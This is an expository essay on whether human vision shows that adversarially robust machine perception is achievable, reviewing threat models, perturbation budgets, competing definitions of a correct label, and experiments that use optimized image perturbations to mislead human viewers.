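# Human vision as an existence proof that robust perception is achievable

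## The argument from human vision and its premises

An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because an instance of it exists. Researchers in computer vision often treat human sight as an instance of robust perception. Image classifiers, which assign labels such as "dog" or "horse" to pictures, make mistakes when someone alters a picture in small, deliberately chosen ways. People who look at an altered picture of a dog usually still see a dog. The argument is that since eyes and brains are physical, a machine that is equally hard to fool must be possible.

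People draw different conclusions from this inference. Some take it to show only that a robust classifier, one whose answers stay the same despite such changes, could exist in principle. Others conclude that engineers should study the visual system and copy it.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a perceiver or classifier err. In the standard illustration, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a neural network then labels the photograph a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this pattern is smaller than 1/255 of the range of pixel values, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store it. Even when the pattern is magnified enough to see, people find no meaningful structure in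 it. The attacker calculates it from the network's parameters, however, so it is not random noise.

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and an attack typically changes many of them slightly. The perturbation budget is the largest change that a test allows the attacker to make, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

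Suppose each pixel has three color values, each between 0 and 1. Turning one black pixel white changes all three values by 1, so the ℓ2 change is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. Shifting every value in the image by 32/255, about an eighth of the scale, gives an ℓ2 change of about 48.7. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, an attacker could turn 300 of the image's 50,176 pixels from black to white, or shift every value by about 20/255.

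A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change, and how often it may try. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, uses similar headings: the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge matters most for the comparison with people. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the change with full knowledge of the target's internal parameters. The attacker usually works out which way to adjust each pixel value to increase the network's error, takes a small step that way, brings the image back within the permitted limit on changes if necessary, and repeats. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one system and tries it on another. Transfer attacks succeed often enough to be a practical worry, and an image that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool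 a sixth.

The main defense is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacked images so that small changes no longer alter its answers. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 74% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The best classifiers get nearly every unaltered CIFAR-10 picture right.

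Robust accuracy stands in for a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, write the error of a classifier h under attack as

P[ there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε such that h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z) ]

where X is a random image, ε is the budget and f gives the true label. One bad z anywhere inside the budget is enough to count against the classifier. An experimenter can only try some of them, so a measured robust accuracy is an optimistic figure, and a better attack can lower it.

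### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from human vision has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Human perception is robust to a stated class of attacks.
2. Human perception is the work of a physical system.
3. What one physical system computes, another can compute.
4. So robust machine perception, against that same class of attacks, is possible.

Two more conclusions often travel with it.

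5. Engineers can build such a machine at acceptable cost.
6. The attempt to build it deserves investment.

Few vision researchers would dispute the second or third premise, but the third requires care in defining the system. The eye resolves fine detail only near the center of gaze, so a person may not see a fine pattern toward the edge of a picture. Some human robustness may therefore come from the eye's optics rather than from how the brain recognizes objects. A machine could copy the optics too (Elsayed and colleagues put a simulated retina in front of their networks), but one that copied only the brain's recognition stage might be easier to fool than a person.

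The argument depends mostly on the first premise, and the words "a stated class" are essential to it because visual illusions show that some images do deceive people. The class can be stated as a limit on the norm of the change to an image. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, describe a "prevailing assumption" in the field, roughly that people keep seeing the same object under any change with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 30.

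The evidence for that assumption was weaker than it sounds. People do withstand random changes of that size. But an image with 150,528 values can change in an enormous number of directions, and Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that random sampling is unlikely to come close to the worst one. Experimenters can search for the worst direction in a network with a white-box attack, but this requires the system's parameters, which no one has for a person. They instead have to compute images on a model of vision and test whether the images also fool people. If the images fail, the model may be at fault, so these attacks give only a lower bound on how sensitive the brain is. Reviewers would rightly ask for a stronger test if a team claimed that a new network was robust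 based on random noise and a few transfer attacks, and the human visual system has never been put through that stronger test.

Any limit on the first premise also limits the conclusion. If we know only that people withstand transfer attacks, the argument supports only the possibility of a machine that withstands transfer attacks. An engineer who copied the visual system perfectly into software would also create a readable file of its parameters, which no brain has. Anyone who obtained the file could mount the white-box attack that nobody can mount on the original. The copy could be exactly as robust as a person in the mathematical sense and still be much easier to defeat in practice.

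### From possible to affordable and worthwhile

Step 5, the claim about resources, needs at least two premises beyond those in the first four steps. The robust classifier has to run fast enough to be useful, and engineers need some procedure for finding it with the data and computing power they can get.

Human vision is evidence that a robust classifier can be efficient. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) remarks that people seem to be both robust and efficient classifiers on natural tasks. Human vision is much weaker evidence that such a classifier can be learned efficiently. The same paper separates the existence of an efficient robust classifier from the ability to learn one, and constructs artificial tasks where the classifier exists but no feasible training procedure will produce it. Human vision developed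 through evolution and years of childhood, which took an unknown amount of computation, so its existence is little evidence of how quickly a robust classifier could be found.

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 by scaling up adversarial training would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They reasonably conclude that the field needs better algorithms and architectures, but the cost premise then depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. A network that resists attacks also doesn't necessarily work as human vision does. Reznik, Sipper and Lapid (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that four robust networks predicted people's labels for a set of contested images less accurately than the majority judgment of other people did.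 Human vision is therefore weak evidence about how far adversarial training in particular can go.

Another way to meet the cost premise is to copy the mechanism behind human robustness from the brain instead of searching for one. This assumes that neuroscientists can identify that mechanism and record it well enough to reproduce it.

Step 6, the claim about investment, is a value judgment, so facts about eyes or brains cannot settle it alone. It also depends on the premise that the attacks people withstand are among those that deployed machines will face, and on a comparison with other uses of the money. The obvious alternative is defense in depth, which means protecting a system with several safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause harm. For example, a company that runs a face-recognition gate could pay for a more robust classifier, or it could post a guard and keep a log of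 who came through. The investment claim can hold even if the cost claim is false, since a funder can reasonably back a project that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. And a robust classifier that is cheap to build might still not be worth building if attackers had an easier way in.

### Who has used the argument, and how strongly

Elsayed and colleagues state the argument most carefully. They recall that before any program could recognize objects, researchers thought one should be possible because the brain does it. If researchers knew for certain that people withstand some class of adversarial examples, they write, that would be "an existence proof for a similar mechanism in machine learning security". They add that if researchers knew for certain that such examples do fool people, the field might have reason to turn from making models robust to designing systems that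 stay secure even when they contain non-robust models.

Both conditionals can apply at once. The brain might resist one class of adversarial examples and fall to another, in which case the first conditional would support work on robustness against the first class, and the second would support building around the weakness to the other. If people turn out to be easy to fool, that removes a reason for thinking robust perception is possible but does not show that it is impossible, so the paper's "perhaps" is justified. Its experiment, in which altered images swayed people who saw them for 63 to 71 milliseconds, gave some support to the second conditional, at least for very brief viewing.

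Learning theorists have made a narrower use of human vision. Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable. The first is that no robust classifier exists, and they argue against it by noting that "humans seem to be robust classifiers with low error rate". They use the same observation to answer an impossibility result by Fawzi and colleagues. In that result's mathematical model, a function turns a random code into an image, and for any classifier a small change to the code is enough to cause an error. If the function does not stretch distances much, a small change to the code is also a small change to the image, so no classifier can be robust. Bubeck and colleagues reply that since people seem robust, the function behind real images probably stretches distances a great deal, so the theorem has little bearing on them. The reply seems sensible to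 me only as a tentative one, because it depends on people seeming robust, and Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that human error is not zero, citing the examples of Elsayed and colleagues.

Degwekar and colleagues make the same point in nearly the same words. Both groups take the human case to support only step 4, that a robust classifier is possible, and treat whether anyone can learn one as an open question.

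Researchers who look to the brain for engineering ideas put the argument more strongly. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) describes biological systems as "naturally robust" and as a source of insights for improving artificial ones. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) turns the argument into a research program. It calls the brain's sensory systems robust and says that primates and humans "are not sensitive to adversarial examples". It proposes to record neural responses at scale, train networks to predict them, work out how those networks achieve robustness, and build the result into AI systems. The proposal includes all six steps of the argument, including the two about cost and investment. However, the paper finds only a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to more robust networks, and it places more hope in the brain as inspiration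 for new algorithms.

They also write that adversarial examples "are defined by their inscrutability to humans". Elsayed and colleagues explicitly reject such definitions. If an image counts as adversarial only when it doesn't fool people, then humans are robust by definition, and their robustness is no longer evidence that robust perception is achievable.

The belief in human robustness remains common. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) lists robustness as an important difference between deep networks and human perception. Guo and colleagues call primate vision the "gold standard" and report a general belief that imitating it will make machines robust, but they dispute this belief using recordings from monkey neurons.

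### Where three objections strike

Three objections to the argument each affect step 1 and one later step. The first is that human robustness is narrow, holding for some tasks and distortions but not others. This shrinks the class of attacks in step 1, and with it the range of attacks that the machine in step 4 would resist. The second is that human robustness is slow. If people resist an altered image only when they have time to study it, step 1 needs a time limit. Step 5 is also weaker, because a machine that copied the longer look might need more computation for every image. The third is that human vision evolved under an ecological threat model, meaning the deceptions that a visual system met in its evolutionary environment, such as camouflage and mimicry. No predator or prey animal could compute an image against the parameters of its opponent's brain, so success against camouflage is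 poor evidence for step 1 when the class of attacks includes computed ones. This objection also weakens the case for investment in step 6 if the buyer of a robust machine mainly fears computed attacks.

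## What counts as a mistake in human perception

The claim that people are robust to some class of attacks is meaningful only if people could turn out not to be, which requires a way to tell when a viewer is wrong about a picture. In the formula for error under attack, a classifier h fails if its answer differs from the true label f somewhere within the budget. If h is a person and f is whatever that person says, h and f always agree, and the person's error is zero at every budget, even one large enough to replace a dog with a cat. The circularity objection is that this would make the first premise of the argument from human vision true by definition, so it could not be evidence about machines. Any network would also be perfectly robust if its own answers defined the true labels.

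Elsayed and colleagues reject defining a mistake as disagreement with people, which would make human error impossible by definition. They compare object recognition with deciding whether a number is prime, where arithmetic determines the right answer and people in a hurry probably get it wrong quite often. They also warn against a second circular definition, which requires an adversarial example to look unchanged. No adversarial example for people could then exist, because a viewer whose answer changes from "dog" to "cat" has perceived a change.

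No calculation can establish the correct label for a picture, so the label has to come from somewhere other than the answer being tested. Plausible sources are the label of the unaltered image, the physical object photographed, the judgment of a viewer with unlimited time, and the agreement of other viewers. These sources can give different labels for the same picture. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog and nine out of ten viewers call the result a cat, those nine are wrong according to the original label and the object photographed, but right according to the agreement of other viewers.

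### Four standards for the correct label

Most robustness research, including *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), treats the unaltered image's label as correct for every altered version within the budget. By this standard, the nine viewers are wrong and the tenth is right, so human adversarial examples are possible.

The standard assumes the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. With a large enough budget, an attacker could replace the dog with a cat, and a viewer who said "cat" would still count as mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it can fail even at the usual budget of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an altered picture of a house that both the attacked network and human observers overwhelmingly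 took for a road, and a picture of the sea that observers consistently took for a mountain.

The physical object seems a firmer standard, because a dog stood in front of the camera whatever anyone says about the photograph. The nine viewers are wrong by this standard too. It differs from the first standard when the photograph was mislabeled. If the labeler took a fox for a dog, the label is "dog" but the object is a fox. The physical standard works well for camouflage, since a moth on bark is a moth whether or not a bird sees it.

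Judging a viewer's answer by the object that was photographed works badly for edited images. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any ordinary scene, and that it is hard to say what the "real" class is when a picture doesn't show a real object. One could use the object in the original photograph, but then a viewer who correctly reports a pasted-in cat would be counted as wrong. A picture made by an image generator has no original object to use.

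The third standard is the judgment of a viewer with unlimited time. Suppose the ten people can look at the altered dog for as long as they like. If they all settle on "dog", the nine who first said "cat" were mistaken. If they all settle on "cat", the altered picture counts as a cat, and only the tenth viewer's first answer was a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues use this check to argue that their images fooled hurried viewers rather than becoming pictures of something else.

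If the judgments of unhurried viewers define the correct answer, only people short of time can be shown to be wrong, so human adversarial examples are possible only for them. Elsayed and colleagues concede that fooling people who have no time limit will require a better source of truth than human labels. Unhurried viewers may also disagree with each other.

Under the fourth standard, the agreement of other viewers, the altered photograph is a cat and the one person who said "dog" made a mistake. Individuals are wrong fairly often by this standard. Reznik and colleagues found that the majority judgment of other participants predicted a person's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. People therefore disagreed with the majority on roughly one choice in seven, though some of those disagreements may be reasonable because the picture was ambiguous.

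If a mistake is defined as disagreeing with the majority, the majority can never be wrong. An attack that fools four viewers out of ten produces four mistakes. One that fools nine in the same way produces only one, and it is assigned to the viewer who saw correctly. One that fools all ten in the same way produces none. Agreement is therefore a poor standard for testing human robustness, because the most successful attacks would go undetected.

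### Noticing a change and misnaming the object

A recent formal definition nevertheless includes agreement. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for checking attacked images with human raters. It covers "unrestricted" attacks, which have no limit on the norm of the change and may recolor a wall or redraw a scene with an image generator. An altered image counts as an adversarial example only if the most common human label is the same before and after the alteration. The altered dog would fail this test even if it fooled a network, because most people now call it a cat.

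Defining the correct label as the one most people give is sensible for grading attacks on machines, since an attacker shouldn't get credit for editing a picture of a dog until it looks like a cat and a network labels it a cat. But under this definition, no adversarial example can fool a majority of people, so nobody can cite the majority's resistance as a discovery about human vision.

The definition also requires that people rate the altered images as about as free of editing as real ones. Fazlija and colleagues tested this by collecting ratings from 346 people for six attacks, three that changed colors and three that used image generators. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". The researchers counted average ratings within 0.2 points of each other as equivalent, a margin they derived from their first three experiments.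 Even the most convincing attack fell far short, with its altered images averaging −0.52 and the real images in the same session averaging 0.59. Altered images from the other five attacks averaged between −1.06 and −1.69.

These ratings measure whether people notice an edit, not whether they misname the object, and people can do either without the other. A person can see that a lizard has turned an unnatural red and still call it a lizard. The nine viewers who said "cat" might have noticed nothing odd about the picture.

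Changes within a norm limit can be visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people were poor at detecting attacked images at small budgets but far better at 8/255. A test at 8/255 is therefore not a test of invisible changes. Nor does people's ability to detect that an image was attacked show that they can name the object in it correctly.

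### A strict criterion

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) think that researchers have used the word "adversarial" too loosely about people. They propose using the same definition for people as for ordinary networks, which requires that a small change to any image can make a person report any class the attacker chooses. In their example, changing a photograph of bananas by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5/255) makes a standard network label the bananas a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, whichever the attacker wants. They believe that no change of that size will make a person see a crocodile, and they call this the "crocodile conjecture".

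Several kinds of human error do not meet the criterion. Some images are hard to recognize even without tampering, and others are ambiguous, like the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Visual illusions depend on particular arrangements of shapes, so nobody can turn an arbitrary photograph into one with a tiny change. The altered dog doesn't qualify either, because it is only one picture with one target class, and cats resemble dogs much more than bananas resemble crocodiles.

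Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment that could change their minds. Viewers would see the altered bananas at the center of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Wichmann and Geirhos expect that the alterations wouldn't fool people, because people rely heavily on the shapes of objects, and tiny changes to pixel values can't move an object's outline very far. They accept that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

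The criterion has an advantage over the four standards because it concerns only what people report, so nobody has to decide what the altered picture "really" shows. If a change of 0.01 could move people from "banana" to any answer an attacker chose, that would be remarkable whatever the correct label was.

However, this standard for vulnerability is much too demanding to test the first premise. Under it, a perceiver is not vulnerable if there is even one image and one target class for which no small change works. The first premise requires that, for nearly every image, no small change produces any wrong answer. A person whom attackers could fool on half of all photographs would still not count as vulnerable under the strict standard. Neither would the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which still classified about 74% of test images correctly under the attacks they tried. The crocodile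 conjecture is probably true, but an attacker could still cause people to make many mistakes.

### Attacked images that no longer show their original class

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why neural networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains so far below their accuracy on unaltered pictures. One possible reason was that nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data. To test this, they worked out scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's performance from its size and its training data.

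They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from image generators at seven levels of quality. For pictures of ideal quality, one of the resulting formulas is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and L is the loss, a measure of error that combines performance on attacked and unaltered images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but slowly: making either one ten times larger reduces its term by only about two fifths. The last term doesn't shrink at all.

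A straight line fitted to the results converts loss, L, into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. With an infinitely large network and unlimited data, L would fall to 0.48, which gives the predicted accuracy plateau of about 90%.

The formulas worked well within the range of the experiments. According to them, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen, and a network with less than a third as many parameters then beat it by about one percentage point with the same training computation. The plateau is a much longer extrapolation, since the best network reached only 73.71%. It also depends on the formula, as another one the researchers fitted leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same straight line would convert to about 87%.

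A limit below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To find out which, the researchers looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team labeled them at their own pace over several days, marked their confidence as low or high, and then labeled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labeled the attacked images as a fourth participant.

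The three people named about 64% of these images correctly on average, and GPT-4 named 44%. The researchers estimated average human accuracy at 90.46% by assuming people would get all the other 7,371 images right. So the human score was also near 90%, close to the limit the formula had predicted for machines.

Their explanation is that some of the attacked images no longer show their original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants named it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were "invalid". In 39% of those, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network, often because the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The others showed no clear object.

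The paper describes the human errors in two ways. It calls them a sign of "brittleness in human visual perception", but it also says that the images are no longer pictures of what their labels say. These descriptions rely on different standards for the correct label. People made mistakes if the correct label is that of the unaltered image, but if it is whatever viewers agree they see, the attack changed a horse into a dog, and the network that answered "dog" was right. The experiment can't show which standard is correct, because both accounts predict the same answers from viewers.

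The explanation is plausible, and the house that became a road independently supports it, but the match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Only three people viewed the images, all from the research team. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also misnamed more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the viewers would have made some of their errors without any attack.

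The figure for humans is also an upper bound, because the viewers faced only a transfer attack. The researchers note that their numbers don't represent how people would do under a direct attack. The predicted limit for networks already assumes a direct attack on each network, so the two limits measure different things, and their agreement may be partly luck.

### Whether perfect robustness makes sense

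If 727 of the 10,000 attacked images no longer show their original class, a network could reach 100% robust accuracy only by making mistakes, such as labeling a picture "horse" when people plainly see a dog. Adversarial training may teach such mistakes, since Bartoldson and colleagues found a training image labeled "horse" that looked like either a dog or a horse after the attack. A perfect score at a fixed budget is therefore the wrong target, and people's failure to reach it doesn't count against the argument from human vision.

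Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human average from 90.46% to 96.46%. This makes the comparison fairer for networks, but it reintroduces some circularity for people, because removing images that people misname raises the human score whatever human vision is like. A better test would use a budget at which one group of unhurried viewers still gives the original labels, and then measure the mistakes of a different group.

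A more radical option is to define mistakes without using correct labels. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov calls two images Doppelgängers if a viewer cannot tell them apart at a given time. A classifier fails if it gives two Doppelgängers different labels.

Kamberov proves that for some tasks no classifier can meet this demand. Suppose that people notice a change in a lamp's brightness only if it is at least 2%. A lamp at 200 units looks much brighter than one at 100, but 36 steps of just under 2%, each too small to see, lead from 100 to 200. A classifier that calls the 100-unit lamp "dim" and the 200-unit lamp "bright" must therefore switch labels between two lamps that look the same, no matter how it is trained.

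The same reasoning seems to apply to digital pictures. Nobody can see a change of 1/255 in one color value of one pixel, yet fewer than 39 million such changes will turn any 224-by-224 picture of a dog into any picture of a cat of the same size. A perceiver that calls the first picture "dog" and the last "cat" must change its answer somewhere along the way, between two images that look identical. Allowing another answer, such as "unsure," only adds more points where the answer changes. So neither people nor machines can be perfectly robust over all possible images.

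This is less damaging than it sounds, because nearly all the images on such a path are blends that no camera would produce, and robust accuracy is measured only on real test images and their close neighbors. If a wide enough gap separates real dogs from real cats, a classifier can switch labels only inside the gap. Kamberov likewise proves that robust classifiers exist when the inputs fall into enough separate groups with no chain of Doppelgängers between them. Such classifiers may be very rare, however, and the proof doesn't provide a way to find one.

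Kamberov's test suits machines better than people. If a network gives different labels to two photographs that look identical to everyone, it has made a mistake by human standards. But a person who reliably calls the original photograph a dog and the altered one a cat can tell them apart, so the two photographs are not Doppelgängers for that person. The only human mistakes the test can detect are inconsistent answers to borderline pictures.

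## Experiments that try to mislead human vision with optimized images

Experiments on human robustness rely on transfer attacks, since nobody can mount a white-box attack on a person. These attacks are stronger with a larger perturbation budget or a network that predicts human vision more closely. The choice of network has mattered more. At the same budget, images computed on ordinary networks barely change what people report, while images computed on adversarially trained networks can change most of their answers.

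### One scale for the budgets

The experiments state their budgets in different norms, which makes the budgets hard to compare. The root-mean-square (RMS) change puts them on one scale. It is the square root of the average squared change, so it equals the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An ℓ2 budget of 30 is an RMS change of 30/388, or 0.077 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale and about 20 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. An ℓ2 budget of 3, a common choice in adversarial training, is an RMS change of about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

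An ℓ∞ budget of 16 out of 255 also limits the RMS change to 16, since no value can change by more than that. For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues put the typical ℓ2 distance between two photographs at about 130, which is an RMS difference of about 85.

The scale doesn't show that the norms differ in how much they let an attacker change a single value. With an ℓ2 budget, an attacker can leave the sky unchanged and concentrate the changes on the dog's face, altering some values there by far more than 20. An ℓ∞ budget doesn't allow changes that large.

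### Brief glimpses of images that fool ten networks

Elsayed and colleagues optimized each image against ten networks at once to make it more likely to transfer. They gave each network a simulated retina that blurred the image toward its edges, as the eye does. They set the amount of blur using measurements of the macaque visual system and the viewer's distance from the screen.

Thirty-eight people sorted pictures into two classes per session: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns to cut short visual processing. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 out of 255 (an ℓ∞ bound). Changes of this size were noticeable but generally didn't affect how people labeled a picture when they had time to look.

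People might make more mistakes on altered pictures simply because the added pattern degrades the image. To test this, the researchers also turned each pattern upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern has nearly the same statistics but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that were not used to compute the images, the flipped patterns changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the original attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

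Another control gave people only wrong answers to choose from. For example, they might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40. If the alteration merely degraded the picture, people should have picked each answer half the time, but they favored the class the attack targeted in all three pairs of classes.

The attack also raised the error rate when the right answer was available. Counting each person once for every pair of classes they worked on gives 91 cases. Elsayed and colleagues report that accuracy was lower on the altered pictures than on the unaltered ones in 69 of these cases, and lower than on the flipped controls in 61. So in about a third of cases, aligning the pattern with the picture reduced accuracy no more than flipping it did. For spiders and snakes, the difference from the flipped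 control was borderline significant.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report a first experiment with exactly the same number of participants for each pair of classes as the earlier study, so the data are probably the same. They estimate that the attack raised errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. They also repeated the cat and dog test with 50 new people and no time limit, and errors were still higher with the attack (13.5% against 8.9%).

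They concede that part of the original effect may therefore come from patterns covering up the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. The flipped control can't rule this out, because a flipped pattern covers different parts of the picture. The airplane test is less open to this objection, since an airplane has no cat or dog features to cover up. It is the experiment's most convincing evidence that the attack pushed people toward a particular answer.

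### Smaller changes and a question about resemblance

Other researchers had disagreed about whether people and networks see the same things in adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could anticipate the labels machines would give to such images, even ones that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that the agreement was weak and varied widely across people and images. When they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers, agreement fell to near chance. They concluded that people had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as color.

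Veerabadran and colleagues designed their next three experiments to detect much weaker effects. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both copies showed the same object, such as an omelet, so the object itself couldn't guide the choice. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants. The alterations had ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.

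Each version of the experiment had a different weakness:

- In one, an attack made a picture of a cat more cat-like in one copy and less cat-like in the other. People might simply have chosen the sharper copy.
- In another, one copy carried an attack toward "cat" and the other carried the same pattern flipped left to right. The attacked copy looked more distorted, although a further test indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.
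- In the last, one copy carried an attack toward, say, "cat" and the other an attack toward "truck". People favored the first when the question was about cats and the second when it was about trucks, so distortion can't explain their answers. However, asking which omelet looks more like a cat is a strange question, and people may have understood it in different ways.

People favored the attacker's choice in all three experiments, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points over the 50% expected from guessing, averaged across budgets. The effect grew with the budget but was still detectable at 2 out of 255. At that budget, people in the last experiment chose as the attack intended on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to compute the images.

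These results show that people are sensitive to the same faint patterns as networks, but not that people misperceive the objects. An effect of 52% amounts to two extra choices in a hundred. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, published by Google DeepMind, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and that people still see the original object clearly. When Veerabadran and colleagues simply asked participants to classify single altered images, participants made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. None of these results contradicts the "crocodile conjecture" of Wichmann and Geirhos, that a tiny change to a photograph of bananas won't make anyone see a crocodile.

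In a fifth experiment, people compared images computed on a convolutional network, which applies small local filters across a picture, with images computed on a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture. They reliably judged the self-attention images to look more like the target. More of the changes in those images were along edges, and the self-attention network relied somewhat more on shape. A weak effect on people may therefore be due only to the attacker's choice of network.

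### Images computed on adversarially trained networks

Gaziv and colleagues tested that possibility with four versions of ResNet50, a convolutional network. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each animal photograph, the researchers computed one change that pushed the network away from the right answer and eight that each pushed it toward a particular wrong answer. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine categories such as dog, frog and crab.

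Images from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at an ℓ2 budget of 30. At the same budget, images from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to report something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attacker aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The rate was 55% when the attack started from photographs gathered from the internet and social media. The attack takes little compute, since one graphics processor computes a batch of 100 images within five minutes.

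| Experiment | Networks attacked | Budget | RMS change out of 255 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks | ℓ∞ of 32 | Up to 32 | Errors 4 to 9 points above the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Several networks together | ℓ∞ of 2 | Up to 2 | 52% choose as intended (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One ordinary network | ℓ2 of 30 | About 20 | Almost none |
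| Gaziv and colleagues | One adversarially trained network | ℓ2 of 30 | About 20 | About 90% of reports changed; 60% choose the target (chance 11%) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the last two come from the same task at the same budget and differ only in how the network was trained. The results in the fourth row refute the "prevailing assumption" that people withstand any change of up to 30, which results like those in the third row had seemed to support.

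The researchers also compared people with a neural network. Testing the network that produced the images would have been a white-box attack, so they used a second network with the same design and training but a different random starting point. The images typically had to be changed about twice as much to make people err at the same rate as this second network.

A factor of two is a small advantage for human vision, which many researchers call the gold standard, and it may be an overestimate. Images optimized on one network should transfer better to a closely related network than to a brain, so some of the apparent human robustness could be a failure of the attack. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds.

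### Whether the viewers are mistaken

Someone who calls an altered photograph of a dog a crab is mistaken only if the attack hasn't actually drawn a crab.

There is a good case that the viewers are mistaken. The change is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending in real photographs of the target category, which had no effect on people's choices within the same size limit. An ordinary edit of that size doesn't turn a dog into a crab, so the network's edits must be much more effective at changing the viewer's answer, which is what people usually mean by an adversarial attack.

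However, an ℓ2 budget of 30 is large enough to draw an object into the image. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that with a budget above 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in a picture of the target object, without using any model of vision. The blending test doesn't address this objection, because blending spreads a faint image of the new animal over the whole picture, while pasting concentrates the change in one place.

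Gaziv and colleagues' tests that started from random noise give the strongest evidence that the images depict something new. People reported the target animal 70% of the time, more often than with photographs. Noise contains no original object to misname, so these viewers were presumably recognizing an animal that the attack had created. Some of the animals didn't look convincing, but a perturbation large enough to produce an animal in noise can probably produce one in a photograph of a dog. The effect on photographs also stayed about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which suggests that the answers weren't just mistakes made in haste.

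The task makes it hard to decide between the two accounts because it allowed only one answer, so someone who saw a dog with crab claws had to choose one animal. In another test, Gaziv and colleagues optimized images toward two categories at once, and the resulting images often combined recognizable features of both. Asking unhurried viewers to list everything they see, and to say which animal was in the original photograph, would be more informative.

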